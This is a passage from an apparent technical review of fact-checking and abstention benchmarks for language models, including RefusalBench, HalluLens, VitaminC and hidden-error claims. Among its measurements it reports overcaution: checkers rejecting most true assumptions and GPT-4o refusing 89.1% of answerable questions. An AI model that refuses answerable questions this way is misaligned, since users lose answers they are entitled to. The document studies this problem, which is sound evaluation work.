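| Gemini 3 Flash, none | 92.3% | 74.0% | 93% | 32.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, web search | 93.7% | 76.3% | 96% | 31.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, four passages | 95.0% | 44.3% | 94% | 42.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, four passages | 96.7% | 32.0% | 97% | 12.9% |

All the checkers in the table rejected more than 90% of the false assumptions, but most also rejected more than half of the true ones. MiniCheck, a model built for fact-checking, accepted at most 46.0% of the true assumptions in Syn-QA². Turning on reasoning made Gemini accept fewer true assumptions in most settings. On Cancer-Myth without evidence, for instance, the share it accepted fell from 32.8% to 21.6%.

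Errors add up when a claim has several assumptions. If a checker wrongly rejects each true assumption with probability q, and the errors are independent, it will challenge a sound claim with n assumptions with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Gemini's best result on Syn-QA² gives q = 0.237. With three assumptions, it would challenge about 56% of sound claims.

This matters because sound questions are much more common in practice. Wang and colleagues labelled 100 real questions to chatbots and found that about 13% had a false presupposition. When they weighted their results to match that rate, simply answering the question scored best overall, and asking the model to identify false assumptions before answering scored worst. The weighting treats a missed falsehood and a needless correction as equally serious, which may be wrong for medical questions. Wang and colleagues also note that patients may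 hold more false beliefs than the average user.

The paper attributes the problem to checkers that reject whatever they can't prove. Its prompt probably contributed, because it allowed only "true" or "false". For example, a patient's question may assume that her nephew has a certain cancer, which no medical page can confirm. If the prompt also allowed "not enough information", the verifier could challenge only the assumptions that the evidence contradicts and report the unconfirmed ones separately.

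## Making a claim or question the evidence cannot settle

A checker that may answer only "true" or "false" cannot correctly judge a claim that the evidence leaves open. Unanswerable wrapping turns a claim or question that the evidence can settle into one it can't, by placing it in a frame that the evidence doesn't settle. The correct response to such a question is abstention, or declining to answer.

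For example, the earlier passage about Bullitt gives the film's year (1968), director, producer and lead actor. It supports "Peter Yates directed Bullitt" but not "Peter Yates directed Bullitt after turning down another film", because it has no information about whether he turned down other films. A verifier that checks only who directed the film will accept both claims.

Let c be the original claim, w the added detail and e the evidence. Suppose e establishes c but neither establishes nor refutes w. Then e can't establish "c and w", because that would establish w. It can't refute "c and w" either, because e establishes c, so refuting the combination would mean refuting w. The correct label is therefore "not enough information". This argument only works if e establishes c, because if e refuted c, it would also refute "c and w".

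### Five ways to leave the matter open

| Method | What the tester does | Claim or question |
|---|---|---|
| Unrecorded detail | Adds a detail that the evidence doesn't cover | Peter Yates directed Bullitt after turning down another film. |
| Missing passage | Deletes the director from the evidence | Peter Yates directed Bullitt. |
| Invented entity | Makes up a film title | Who directed The Lanternmoth Affair? |
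| Ambiguity | Adds that the British filmmaker Steve McQueen directed 12 Years a Slave | Which country is Steve McQueen from? |
| Conflict | Adds a second source that dates Bullitt to 1969 | Bullitt came out in 1968. |

DeSePtion makes claims unverifiable by adding an unrecorded detail, while the CRUMQs questions require passages from outside the collection to answer. Swapping an entity can also remove the answer by accident.

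In a conflict, one source supports the claim and another refutes it, whereas the other methods leave too little evidence. Some label schemes have a separate verdict for this, such as QuanTemp's "conflicting". In a scheme with only three verdicts, "not enough information" is the closest fit, but a careful reader might reasonably side with the more reliable source. The tester should therefore use sources of equal standing or state how to treat a conflict.

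Most of these items can't be settled from the evidence supplied but could be settled from another source. Someone could look up who directed Bullitt, for example. The exceptions are questions that no source can settle, such as who will win an Oscar in 2050 or which of two films is more beautiful. As with the edited evidence about The Nice Guys, a language model that supplies the deleted name from memory has made a mistake only if the tester told it to use the passage alone.

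### When silence counts as refutation

In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had language models write encyclopaedia articles from memory, then used a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, to judge the claims in them. A claim can be labelled "refuted" only when the evidence contains a statement that contradicts it. For example, evidence that a school opened in 1850 refutes the claim that it opened in 1920, but evidence that the school is in Paris and offers art programmes does not settle it.

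For a random sample of subjects with a Wikipedia page, Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims written by GPT-5 mini, refuted 1.2%, and neither supported nor refuted 30.5%. A judge that counted this last group as false would have called nearly 32% of the claims false instead of 1.2%.

An open claim may still be false, though. As the articles moved from one link to six links away from the starting subject, the share of open claims rose from 4% to 43%, while the refuted share never exceeded 2%. Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the model wasn't asserting more falsehoods about the remoter subjects. Their evidence can't show this, because it doesn't establish how many of the open claims were false.

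More evidence can settle some claims. Of 1,000 sampled subjects, 433 had no Wikipedia page. A search of other selected websites found usable evidence for 311 of those, and this evidence supported 57.6% of the claims about them.

Even with the rule, "refuted" was the hardest verdict to apply. One person reviewed 99 of the judge's Wikipedia verdicts, 33 of each kind, and agreed with 81.8% of the refuted ones, compared with 87.9% of the supported and 93.9% of the open ones. (The person's own total of 24 refuted claims can't be right, because 81.8% of 33 is already 27.)

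The rule also has a gap. Suppose the evidence is "The jury had exactly three members: Ana, Ben and Carla", and the claim is that Dev was on the jury. The evidence doesn't mention Dev, so the rule requires "not enough information". But with J(x) meaning that x was on the jury, the evidence establishes

∀x [J(x) → (x = Ana ∨ x = Ben ∨ x = Carla)]

If Dev is a different person, he wasn't on the jury, and the correct verdict is "refuted". The claim could not be settled if the evidence were "The jury included Ana, Ben and Carla".

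Saeed and Razniewski's definition of "refuted" would allow the right answer here, since the complete list is incompatible with the claim, but their instruction about unmentioned subjects forbids it. A program also changes "refuted" to "insufficient" whenever the judge's explanation contains a phrase such as "does not mention". It would therefore overturn a correct verdict if the judge wrote "the complete list does not mention Dev". The program changed only 2.3% of refuted verdicts, so its effect on the overall results is tiny, but it would overturn many more correct verdicts in a test built around membership lists. A better rule would be to treat an omission as refuting a claim only when the evidence is known to cover every case.

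Some cases fall in between. Suppose a long biography of a director would mention an Oscar 95% of the time if he had won one, and the chance that he had won was 50% before anyone read the book. If the book mentions no Oscar, the chance falls to 0.025 ÷ (0.025 + 0.5), or about 5%. Whether that justifies the label "refuted" depends on the standard of proof, so a tester should state the standard or avoid such items.

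### Questions that look answerable

The best-known early test of abstention is *SQuAD 2.0* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018), in which a system must either find the answer in a passage or decline to answer. People wrote its unanswerable questions to look answerable from the passage. For example, if a passage about the film *Bullitt* names several people but not the writer, "Who wrote Bullitt?" would be a good question, because a system that looks for a name near the film's title will find one. "What is the melting point of copper?" would be a poor question, because the passage is obviously about something else.

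SQuAD 2.0 covers missing answers, and later collections added other reasons to abstain, such as ambiguity. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets covering six situations that call for abstention. Its main finding is that reasoning LLMs fail on unanswerable questions.

Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, object that later models can memorise these fixed sets. They instead generate new items by editing answerable questions, controlling both the kind of flaw and its severity.

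### Why every wrapped item needs an answerable twin

A system can make two kinds of error on an abstention test. It can fail to answer when the evidence settles the matter (a false refusal), or it can give an answer or a firm verdict when the evidence doesn't settle it (a false acceptance, which Muhamed and colleagues call a missed refusal). As with MultiHoax, a test that contains only unanswerable items can't detect false refusals.

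Suppose a test has 100 wrapped claims, each with a twin that the evidence supports. The twin of the claim about Yates turning down a film might be "Peter Yates directed Bullitt with Steve McQueen in the lead". It also adds a detail, but one that the evidence records. Here are two invented verifiers:

| | Always abstains | Abstains selectively |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on wrapped claims | 100 | 80 |
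| Correct on twins | 0 | 80 |
| False acceptance | 0% | 20% |
| False refusal | 100% | 15% |
| Accuracy on all 200 claims | 50% | 80% |
| Pair accuracy | 0% | 60% to 80% |

On the wrapped claims alone, the verifier that always abstains gets a perfect score and beats the useful one by 20 points. (The selective verifier wrongly calls five of the twins "refuted", which is an error but not a refusal.)

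The tester can also make a twin by restoring a deleted passage to the evidence and leaving the claim unchanged, so the verifier can't use signs of editing in the claim to decide when to abstain.

### RefusalBench

Muhamed and colleagues wrote 176 editing instructions, about ten for each combination of six kinds of uncertainty and three intensities. A low-intensity edit introduces a slight difficulty that a competent model should resolve, so the question stays answerable. After a medium- or high-intensity edit, the model should refuse to answer. The low-intensity items therefore partly serve as answerable twins, although they aren't matched one to one with the others.

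One set has 1,600 items made from 100 questions with a single passage each. Another has 1,506 items made from 100 questions with ten passages each, some of them irrelevant. Four models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Amazon's Nova Pro) wrote the edits, and an edit was kept only if all four approved it. An expert checked 180 items from each set and passed 93.1% of the single-passage items and 88.3% of the ten-passage items.

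The original question in the paper's main example is a weak starting point because a strict reader might refuse to answer it even before the edit. The question is when the East India Company took control of India, and the listed answer is 1611. But in the passage, the company "gained a foothold in India in 1611", which isn't the same as control. The edit shortens the name to "the company" and adds a sentence about the Dutch East India Company, which makes the question ambiguous.

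The table shows how often models answered a question that they should have refused, averaged over the nine leading models in the study.

| Kind of uncertainty | Example | Answered, one passage | Answered, ten passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | "The bat" could be an animal or sports equipment. | 50.1% | 32.4% |
| Contradiction | Revenue is both $10 million and $12 million. | 12.3% | 44.2% |
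| Missing information | The passage doesn't name the chief executive. | 11.5% | 56.9% |
| False premise | The question assumes a division that doesn't exist. | 4.3% | 11.9% |
| Wrong level of detail | The question asks for a city's average income, but the passage gives two salaries. | 5.7% | 52.8% |
| Opinion or prediction | The question asks which painting is more beautiful, but the passage gives only their sizes. | 9.5% | 33.3% |

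When models were given one passage, ambiguity caused by far the most false acceptances. When given ten, they also answered more than half the questions whose answer was missing, perhaps because irrelevant passages contained something that resembled an answer. Some of these questions may also be faulty, because a fact deleted from one passage can remain in another. But the expert rejected 13.3% of the missing-information questions checked in the ten-passage set, which is too few to explain most of the errors.

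### False refusals beside false acceptances

The next table gives both error rates for five of the models. The d′ columns measure how well a model separates questions it should refuse from questions it should answer. Each d′ value is rough because it is calculated, with the earlier formula, from a single pair of error rates.

| Model | False refusal, one passage | False acceptance, one passage | d′ | False refusal, ten passages | False acceptance, ten passages | d′ |
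|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 17.8% | 21.5% | 1.71 | 32.9% | 47.9% | 0.50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.5% | 15.0% | 1.70 | 28.7% | 47.1% | 0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 32.2% | 10.9% | 1.69 | 26.4% | 47.0% | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.7% | 10.1% | 1.62 | 53.6% | 29.7% | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 62.8% | 4.3% | 1.39 | 89.1% | 6.0% | 0.32 |

On single passages, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 have almost the same d′. Claude refuses more of both the answerable and the unanswerable questions than o4-mini does, so the two differ mainly in how cautious they are.

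GPT-4o has the lowest false-acceptance rate in both sets, so it would rank first on a test made only of unanswerable questions. But with ten passages, it refused 94.0% of the questions it should have refused and 89.1% of those it should have answered, so it barely distinguished the two kinds. The false refusals on single passages are especially informative because the researchers had kept only questions that all the leading models answered correctly before editing.

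The study's main score, refusal accuracy, is stricter because a model must refuse and also pick the right reason from a list. Claude Sonnet 4 did best on single passages, at 73.0%, and DeepSeek-R1 did best on ten, at 47.4%. The paper describes questions at the wrong level of detail as nearly unsolvable on this measure, since no model scored above 31.1% on them. But with one passage, the models answered only 5.7% of these questions. Mostly they refused and gave "missing information" as the reason, which is defensible when 48 of 50 salaries are missing. A verifier with three verdicts needs only to recognise that the evidence is insufficient, so the models did well on these questions for that purpose.

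Claude Sonnet 4's lead also warrants some caution, because the model helped write the items, could veto their inclusion in the test, and judged the responses in the single-passage set. GPT-4o and Nova Pro also wrote and approved items but did not score highest, so those roles alone don't guarantee a high score.

### Does refusal improve with size?

Muhamed and colleagues tested more than 30 model variants and concluded that the ability to refuse scales independently of the ability to answer. In the Qwen 1.5 family, answer accuracy rose from 13.0% at 4 billion parameters to 56.1% at 7 billion, but refusal accuracy stayed below 17% at every size up to 72 billion. In OLMo 2, refusal accuracy rose steadily from 5.1% to 19.3% between 1 and 32 billion parameters, while answer accuracy peaked at 7 billion. Llama 3.1's refusal accuracy roughly tripled between 8 and 70 billion parameters, while its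 answer accuracy fell slightly.

The abstract's claim that scale doesn't improve performance is too strong, because refusal improved with size in two of the three families. "Independently" is also too strong. A false refusal counts against answer accuracy, so a model that only becomes more cautious will tend to score higher on refusal and lower on answer accuracy. Greater caution could partly explain Llama's results. Comparing d′ across sizes would help to distinguish it from better judgement.

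There is less evidence on reasoning. When Claude Sonnet 4 was given up to 4,096 tokens for reasoning, its refusal accuracy stayed between 71.9% and 73.9%, and its answer accuracy fell from 57.7% to 56.1%. This fits AbstentionBench's subtitle, but the result comes from a single model.

Training may matter more. Muhamed and colleagues compared OLMo 2 models with and without direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. This training raised refusal accuracy by 2.8 points on average, mostly because the 7-billion-parameter model gained 11.6 points. The smallest model appears to have lost 4 points. So training can improve refusal, but this method didn't do so reliably. The newest models in the study date from 2025, so it doesn't show how the leading models of late 2026 would do.

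### Asking about things that don't exist

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tests abstention without supplying any evidence. It asks models about invented animals, plants, medicines, businesses, events and products. A program creates the names of the animals, plants and medicines by mixing parts of real names, as in the animal "Penapis lusitanica". Language models make up the other names, such as Storyhouse for a bookshop in Hong Kong. The false-acceptance rate is the share of requests for which a model supplies information about the invented thing.

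Mixing names produces a nearly unlimited supply of new items, so models can't memorise the test. The tester still has to confirm that each name is unused. A name's absence from a reference list is evidence of this only if the list is close to complete. A register of approved medicines may be complete enough, but no list covers every bookshop.

The same method can also test a verifier that receives evidence. For example, the verifier might receive a page about a related animal and have to judge the claim that Penapis lusitanica lives in Portugal. The claim sounds plausible because "lusitanica" refers to a Roman province that covered much of Portugal, but the page doesn't settle it.

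To measure false refusals, Bang and colleagues generated 5,000 answerable questions from Wikipedia and tested 13 models from 2024 on them. The last column below is calculated from their results.

| Model | Refused to answer | Wrong when it answered | Right, all questions | Wrong, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1% | 48.4% | 8.7% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.8% | 26.8% | 31.6% | 11.6% |
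| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.0% | 50.2% | 39.8% | 40.1% |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 45.2% | 52.6% | 43.3% |
| Mistral Nemo | 1.1% | 75.5% | 24.2% | 74.7% |

GPT-4o rarely refused here, although it was the most cautious of the five models in the RefusalBench table. How readily it abstains evidently depends on the task and the prompt, so a false-refusal rate from one test doesn't apply to another.

"False refusal" also means something slightly different in Bang and colleagues' test. They assume that the models were trained on Wikipedia and should therefore be able to answer the questions. A model that declines to answer because it can't recall a fact counts as having failed, even though guessing would be worse. A verifier given gold evidence doesn't need to recall the fact, so failed recall wouldn't justify its refusal.

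Which model is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a refusal earns nothing and a wrong answer loses k points. GPT-4o would average 0.526 − 0.433k points per question, and Llama 3.1 405B would average 0.316 − 0.116k. The two averages are equal when k is about 0.66. Above that, the Llama model scores higher, even though it refuses more than half of the questions.

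## Whether the failures show surface matching

A verifier that accepts the claim about The Nice Guys whether the year is 2016 or 2013 seems to have matched the wording and ignored the evidence. The argument for that conclusion has four steps:

1. The edit changes what the evidence implies, so the correct verdict changes.
2. The wording of the claim stays almost the same.
3. The verifier's verdict doesn't change.
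4. Therefore the verdict followed the wording and not the evidence.

The first three steps show that the verifier didn't react properly to the edit, but they don't show what it did react to. At least four explanations other than surface matching fit the same result.

| Rival explanation | Why the verdict stays the same | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | The edit didn't really change the correct verdict. | Have people judge the edited claim without seeing the intended label. |
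| Memory | The verifier recalled an answer from training. | Record its verdict without evidence, then edit the evidence and leave the claim alone. |
| Lenient threshold | The verifier noticed a problem but not a big enough one to reject the claim. | Add true claims and measure discrimination (d′). |
| Failure to combine facts | The verifier tried to check the altered part and got it wrong. | Ask for the combined fact separately. |

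Other explanations fit some of the failures described earlier better than surface matching does. The correct label for claims with masked numbers is disputed, and Gemini 2.5 Flash detected the difference between $330,000 and $300,000 but accepted it. Memorized facts affect results mainly when the tester edits the evidence or when the model has memorized the fact incorrectly.

The strongest evidence for surface matching so far is the Qwen3-8B model that caught only 8.7% of false numbers after training on unedited claims. It did far better before that training, so it had been able to make the comparison. Its d′ also fell from about 1.4 to 0.4, which a more lenient threshold wouldn't explain.

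### Judging a claim without any evidence

The earliest evidence came from claim-only baselines, verifiers that are given only the claim. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT on FEVER claims without their evidence. The model was right 61.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for always giving the same verdict. Its accuracy was only about 8 points below that of NSMN, a leading system from the 2018 FEVER contest that used evidence.

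To find the telltale phrases, they scored each phrase w against each verdict l with a measure called local mutual information:

LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) × log[p(l | w) ÷ p(l)]

Here p(w, l) is how often the phrase and the verdict occur together, and p(l | w) is the share of the phrase's occurrences that have that verdict. The score is high only for phrases that are both common and strongly tied to one verdict. "Did not" scored highest for refuted claims, which accounted for 83% of its occurrences in the training set and 90% in the development set. "Yet to", "refused to" and "failed to" scored nearly as high. FEVER's annotators evidently kept negating claims in a few stock ways despite the redesigned interface.

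A claim-only verifier might also succeed by using facts learned from other text. Schuster and colleagues checked this with InferSent, an older model that represents each word as a list of numbers. It scored 57.3% with lists learned from a large body of text, which carry some information about the world, and 54.1% with random lists. Most of its success therefore didn't depend on knowledge from outside FEVER. BERT was trained on Wikipedia, so the same may not be true of its 61.7%.

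In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), RoBERTa scored 61.5% on claims alone and 88.9% on claims with evidence. With only the supported and refuted claims, it scored 79.1% and 92.2%. On two other collections, MultiFC and Liar-Plus, the claim-only model did better, but the text paired with each claim there isn't evidence for or against it.

The model with evidence scored 88.9% and the claim-only model scored 61.5%, so on at least 27% of the claims, the model with evidence was right and the claim-only model was wrong. The scores don't show whether the model with evidence used it on the remaining claims.

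A claim-only baseline must also have no access to the evidence. Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, trained small language models on FEVER and predicted the verdict from the models' internal states at the words of the claim. The models processed the evidence before the claim, so those states already contained information about the evidence. When they swapped the evidence, the "claim-only" prediction followed the new evidence 96% of the time. They nevertheless attribute the predictor's high accuracy to the wording of the claim.

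### The symmetric test set

Schuster and colleagues then built a test on which cues in the claim are useless. They took a FEVER claim and its evidence, wrote a second claim and a second piece of evidence that state a contrary fact, and combined each claim with each piece of evidence:

| | "Timothy Simon Roth is an English actor and director." | "Timothy Simon Roth is an American actor and director." |
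|---|---|---|
| Tim Roth is an English actor. | Supported | Refuted |
| Tim Roth is an American actor. | Refuted | Supported |

Each claim and each piece of evidence appears once with each verdict, so a verifier that ignores either one gets exactly two of the four pairs right. The full set has 239 such groups, or 956 pairs. Two people labelled 285 of the pairs and agreed with the intended verdicts in 94% of cases, so wrong labels can explain only a small part of a large drop in accuracy.

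| Verifier | Supported and refuted FEVER claims | Generated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| NSMN | 81.8% | 58.7% |
| ESIM | 80.8% | 55.9% |
| BERT | 86.2% | 58.3% |

The gain over ignoring the evidence may be larger than these scores make it look. The paper describes them as accuracy on the generated pairs, which suggests that they leave out the original pair in each group. NSMN had judged all the original pairs correctly, so if it had looked only at the claims, it would have got just one of the other three pairs in each group right, or 33%. Its 58.7% suggests that the evidence changed many of its verdicts, though not nearly enough.

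The drop does not come only from the telltale phrases, either. Schuster and colleagues gave extra weight in training to claims that contained such a phrase but had a different verdict from the usual one. This cut the share of "did not" occurrences found in refuted claims from 83% to 35%, about what chance would produce, but BERT's score on the generated pairs rose by only 3.3 points, to 61.6%. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) compares several methods for reducing such biases. An ordinary BERT model scored 55.1% on the symmetric test, and the best method reached 66.3%. Either the methods missed many of the cues, or the verifiers had other problems as well. One possible problem is reliance on memory, since evidence that Tim Roth is American contradicts what BERT could have learned from Wikipedia.

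### Able to ignore the evidence, or actually ignoring it

A strong claim-only baseline proves that a verifier could do well without the evidence. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, object to assuming that it therefore ignores the evidence. They compare the situation to a person learning a task from examples that make cheating possible. The person has to cheat if they see only half of each example, but may learn the task properly if they see the whole example.

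Srikanth and Rudinger tested this on natural language inference, which is the same task with the evidence called the premise and the claim called the hypothesis. A RoBERTa model from 2019 scored 70% on hypotheses alone and 91% with the premises. They then chose items whose answers were probably easy to guess from the hypothesis and rewrote 300 premises by hand so that the correct answer changed. For example, they changed a premise about a girl walking an ox in a green field so that she rides it through the Sahara, which makes the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" true.

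The model with full input got 76% to 90% right on five of the six kinds of change. Since the hypotheses hadn't changed, it must have used the premises. But it got only 42% right (21 of 50) when the edit made a previously undecided hypothesis true. The paper's description of accuracy as consistently above 70% doesn't account for this result. In fact-checking, this kind of edit corresponds to a change from "not enough information" to "supported".

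In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) automated the check by giving a model the hypothesis with a premise from an unrelated item. The correct answer is then almost always "neutral", so a model that keeps its earlier "true" or "false" isn't using the premise. Deleting the premise would be less informative, because a model may behave oddly on an incomplete input that it never saw in training.

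Researchers found that, across ten datasets and four tasks, reliance on one part of the input depended mainly on the data. More worked examples in the prompt made GPT-3, a 2020 model, more accurate on the ordinary test but less sensitive to the premise, so better accuracy doesn't guarantee better use of evidence. Passing the test of sensitivity to the premise doesn't prove much either, because a verifier could pass by noticing that the premise and the hypothesis share no words, which is itself surface matching.

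### Keeping the claim and revising the evidence

VitaminC, which supplied the revised-evidence pairs for the tests on numbers, makes this harder because the old and new evidence are nearly identical. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021) built it mainly from real Wikipedia edits, as described in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*. One edit raised the figure for worldwide Prius sales from 4.7 million to 5.264 million, so a claim that sales exceeded 5 million goes from refuted to supported.

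If a verifier's verdict depends only on the claim, whether through a phrase such as "did not" or a memorized fact, then V(c, e₁) = V(c, e₂) for any two pieces of evidence. When e₁ supports the claim and e₂ refutes it, such a verifier must get one of them wrong. A verifier that gets both right must therefore use the evidence. Editing the claim doesn't guarantee this, because the verifier may reject the edited claim for sounding odd or for contradicting a memorized fact.

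This design still allows one kind of surface matching, because the supporting sentence might share more words with the claim than the refuting one does. To prevent this, annotators had to avoid copying exact phrases and figures where possible. For example, neither version of the evidence contains the number in "more than 5 million".

Trained annotators examined 304,671 revised sentences and found that 35% of the revisions changed a fact. Claims based on these revisions and on invented ones make up more than 400,000 claim-evidence pairs. The table gives results for two sizes of ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, with a flip rate in the last column.

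| Model and training data | FEVER accuracy | Accuracy on real revisions | Symmetric test | Verdict changed with the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT-base, FEVER | 95.1% | 54.8% | 81.2% | 55.5% |
| ALBERT-base, FEVER and VitaminC | 94.2% | 86.3% | 91.6% | 85.9% |
| ALBERT-xlarge, FEVER | 96.5% | 58.6% | 87.1% | 64.6% |
| ALBERT-xlarge, FEVER and VitaminC | 96.1% | 88.9% | 94.8% | 90.9% |

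The smaller model, trained on FEVER alone, scored almost perfectly on FEVER but kept its verdict in 44% of cases where the evidence had switched between supporting and refuting the claim. It may have relied on a cue in the claim or a remembered fact, or it may have failed to detect a small change in the evidence. Training on revised evidence removed most of these errors and barely lowered its performance on FEVER.

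The scores on the symmetric set are another reason not to infer too much from a claim-only baseline. Both ALBERT models were trained on FEVER, including its telltale phrases, but scored 81% and 87%, far above BERT's 58% in 2019. The two studies may not have used identical training and test data, but the difference still suggests that cues in the training data encourage a model to rely on them without determining how much it does.

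### Checking only the most prominent part

All these tests check whether a verifier neglects the evidence. A verifier can also fail by checking only part of the claim, even if it reads the evidence carefully. Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Verification Fails* that most existing tests can't detect this, because the false claims in them usually contain one conspicuous error.

They treat a claim c as a set of constraints, C(c), each of which is something that has to be true. Two ways of checking the claim against evidence E are then:

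- Full checking: accept c only if, for every constraint in C(c), some part of E establishes it.
- Salient-constraint checking: accept c if a single piece of evidence in E establishes c*, the most prominent constraint.

In practice, c* is the claim's main assertion, which a verifier can check against one sentence, table cell or point on a chart. Full checking follows the closed-world assumption, under which a claim without support counts as false. "Refuted" and "not enough information" therefore become one verdict, "infeasible".

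If a tester changes the main number in a claim, c* is false and both methods reject the claim. If everything in the claim is true, both accept it. A test made up only of these two kinds of claims can't distinguish the methods, however many items it has. The methods give different results only when c* is true and some less prominent constraint is false. Liu and colleagues call such claims compositionally infeasible. Their term also covers claims whose parts don't contradict each other, so "hidden-error claims" is clearer here.

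One item comes from a breast cancer trial that admits only Japanese women with a previously untreated, HER2-positive tumour larger than 2 cm. The false claim gives the cancer type and tumour size correctly but adds that women are eligible "regardless of their geographic or ethnic background". A verifier that checks only the medical criteria will accept the claim.

To produce such claims, GPT-5 mini starts from a true claim and builds a reasoning graph with three layers:

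1. Five observations, each stated directly in the source, such as "Only Japanese women are eligible."
2. Three context statements, each of which combines at least two observations.
3. Three interpretations, each of which combines at least two context statements.

The model then corrupts one statement in the second or third layer, leaves the observations unchanged and writes a claim that follows from the corrupted statement. Liu and colleagues did this for clinical trial reports, scientific tables and charts. After one of them checked every item, 203 claims remained for the reports, 200 for the tables and 180 for the charts.

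### How much worse the models did

The table shows the percentage of false claims each model rejected, first for standard claims and then for claims with a hidden error. The drops in brackets are based on unrounded figures.

| Model | Clinical trials | Tables | Charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.1 → 88.7 (5.4) | 93.0 → 91.0 (2.0) | 92.5 → 87.7 (4.8) |
| GPT-5 mini | 91.1 → 84.7 (6.4) | 92.0 → 82.5 (9.5) | 84.5 → 73.4 (11.2) |
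| o4-mini | 91.1 → 76.8 (14.2) | 88.0 → 77.0 (11.0) | 87.8 → 63.4 (24.4) |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.1 → 73.4 (11.7) | 81.0 → 67.0 (14.0) | 59.2 → 50.7 (8.4) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.6 → 73.9 (12.7) | 89.0 → 74.0 (15.0) | 87.3 → 60.6 (26.7) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.6 → 82.3 (9.3) | 91.5 → 83.5 (8.0) | 90.6 → 76.1 (14.5) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.6 → 86.2 (5.4) | 92.5 → 89.5 (3.0) | 94.8 → 83.1 (11.7) |
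| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.1 → 84.7 (6.4) | 90.5 → 87.5 (3.0) | 91.1 → 85.9 (5.1) |

(The paper's text gives the range for clinical trials as 3.0 to 12.7 points, but its own table has 5.4 to 14.2.)

Accuracy fell in all 24 comparisons, but some of the drops are too small to mean much individually. The study's stated sampling error is 3 points, but the 95% interval on a difference between two sets is wider, at roughly plus or minus 5 to 6 points for sets of about 200 claims and accuracies around 90%. None of GPT-5.4's three drops is clearly distinguishable from zero. Gemini 3 Flash's drops are well outside the margin, even though the interval widens to about plus or minus 8 points at its lower accuracies.

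Larger models did better but still rejected fewer of the false claims with a hidden error than of the standard ones. Qwen3-32B rejected 93.6% of the standard false claims about clinical trials and 73.4% of those with a hidden error. The study dates from April 2026, so it doesn't cover the leading models of late 2026.

Liu and colleagues conclude that salient-constraint checking is the default procedure. Their own definitions make that hard to accept as stated. A verifier that always used the shortcut would accept every hidden-error claim and score 0%, but the eight models scored between 50.7% and 91.0%. Suppose instead that a model takes the shortcut on a share s of claims and otherwise does as well as on the standard ones. Then

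hidden-error accuracy = (1 − s) × standard accuracy

The value of s is about 6% for GPT-5.4 on clinical trials and about 31% for Gemini 3 Flash on charts, the largest among the eight models. Even these values hold only if the shortcut causes the whole drop.

### Shortcut, threshold, label or difficulty?

A lenient threshold explains much of the difference between models. On clinical trials, Gemini 3 Flash's drop was more than twice Claude Sonnet 4.5's, but Claude also rejected 24.3% of the true claims, compared with 13.9% for Gemini. From these figures, d′ for separating true claims from hidden-error claims is about 1.7 for Gemini and 1.8 for Claude, so the two models separated them almost equally well. GPT-5.4 was somewhat better, at about 2.1.

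Part of the drop within each model may have the same cause. On average, the models also accepted true claims with this more complex structure more often than standard true claims. A claim that combines several correct observations may sound better supported, whether it is true or false.

Wrong labels probably account for some errors too. The author who checked the items could see the intended flaw, which makes it easier to agree that there is one. One published example starts with the true statement that a model using a method called TVmax scored highest in a table. The corrupted version is that TVmax models "consistently achieve the highest accuracy across all attention settings". The table covers three settings. A TVmax model scored highest in two of them, and nobody tested one in the third. The table therefore neither proves nor contradicts the corrupted statement, although the study's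 definition of a hidden error requires a contradiction. Still, bad labels should affect all the models to a similar degree, so they can't explain why Gemini 3 Flash lost 26.7 points on charts and GPT-5.4 only 4.8.

The models may have skipped the less prominent constraint, or they may have tried to check it and failed. To investigate, Liu and colleagues gave the models parts of the reasoning graph as hints. The observations alone didn't reliably help. Adding the context statements helped somewhat, and adding the interpretations brought accuracy close to 100% on clinical trials and tables. On charts, accuracy only returned to the level without hints. They infer that the models have the relevant facts but can't combine them.

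The hints can't fully settle the question, because they also make the error easier to spot. A model that reads "Eligibility is restricted to Japanese women with primary invasive breast cancer" can reject the false claim by comparing two sentences. That would help both a model that can't combine facts and one that can but stopped checking too early. The original rules also already state that only Japanese women are eligible, so this item doesn't require much combining. A better test would be to ask the model who may join the trial before showing it the claim. If it answered correctly and then accepted the claim, it could combine the facts but hadn't used the result.

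The prompting experiment is stronger evidence that the hidden errors are hard to detect. Prompts telling Gemini 3 Flash to list every part of the claim and check each one made it reject more hidden-error claims, but also more true ones, and it never matched its accuracy on the standard false claims. If it had failed only because it was taking a shortcut, these prompts should have fixed the problem. Its results under five prompts lay along a single ROC curve, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell on the same curve. Training Qwen3-8B on hidden-error claims similarly made it reject more claims of every kind.

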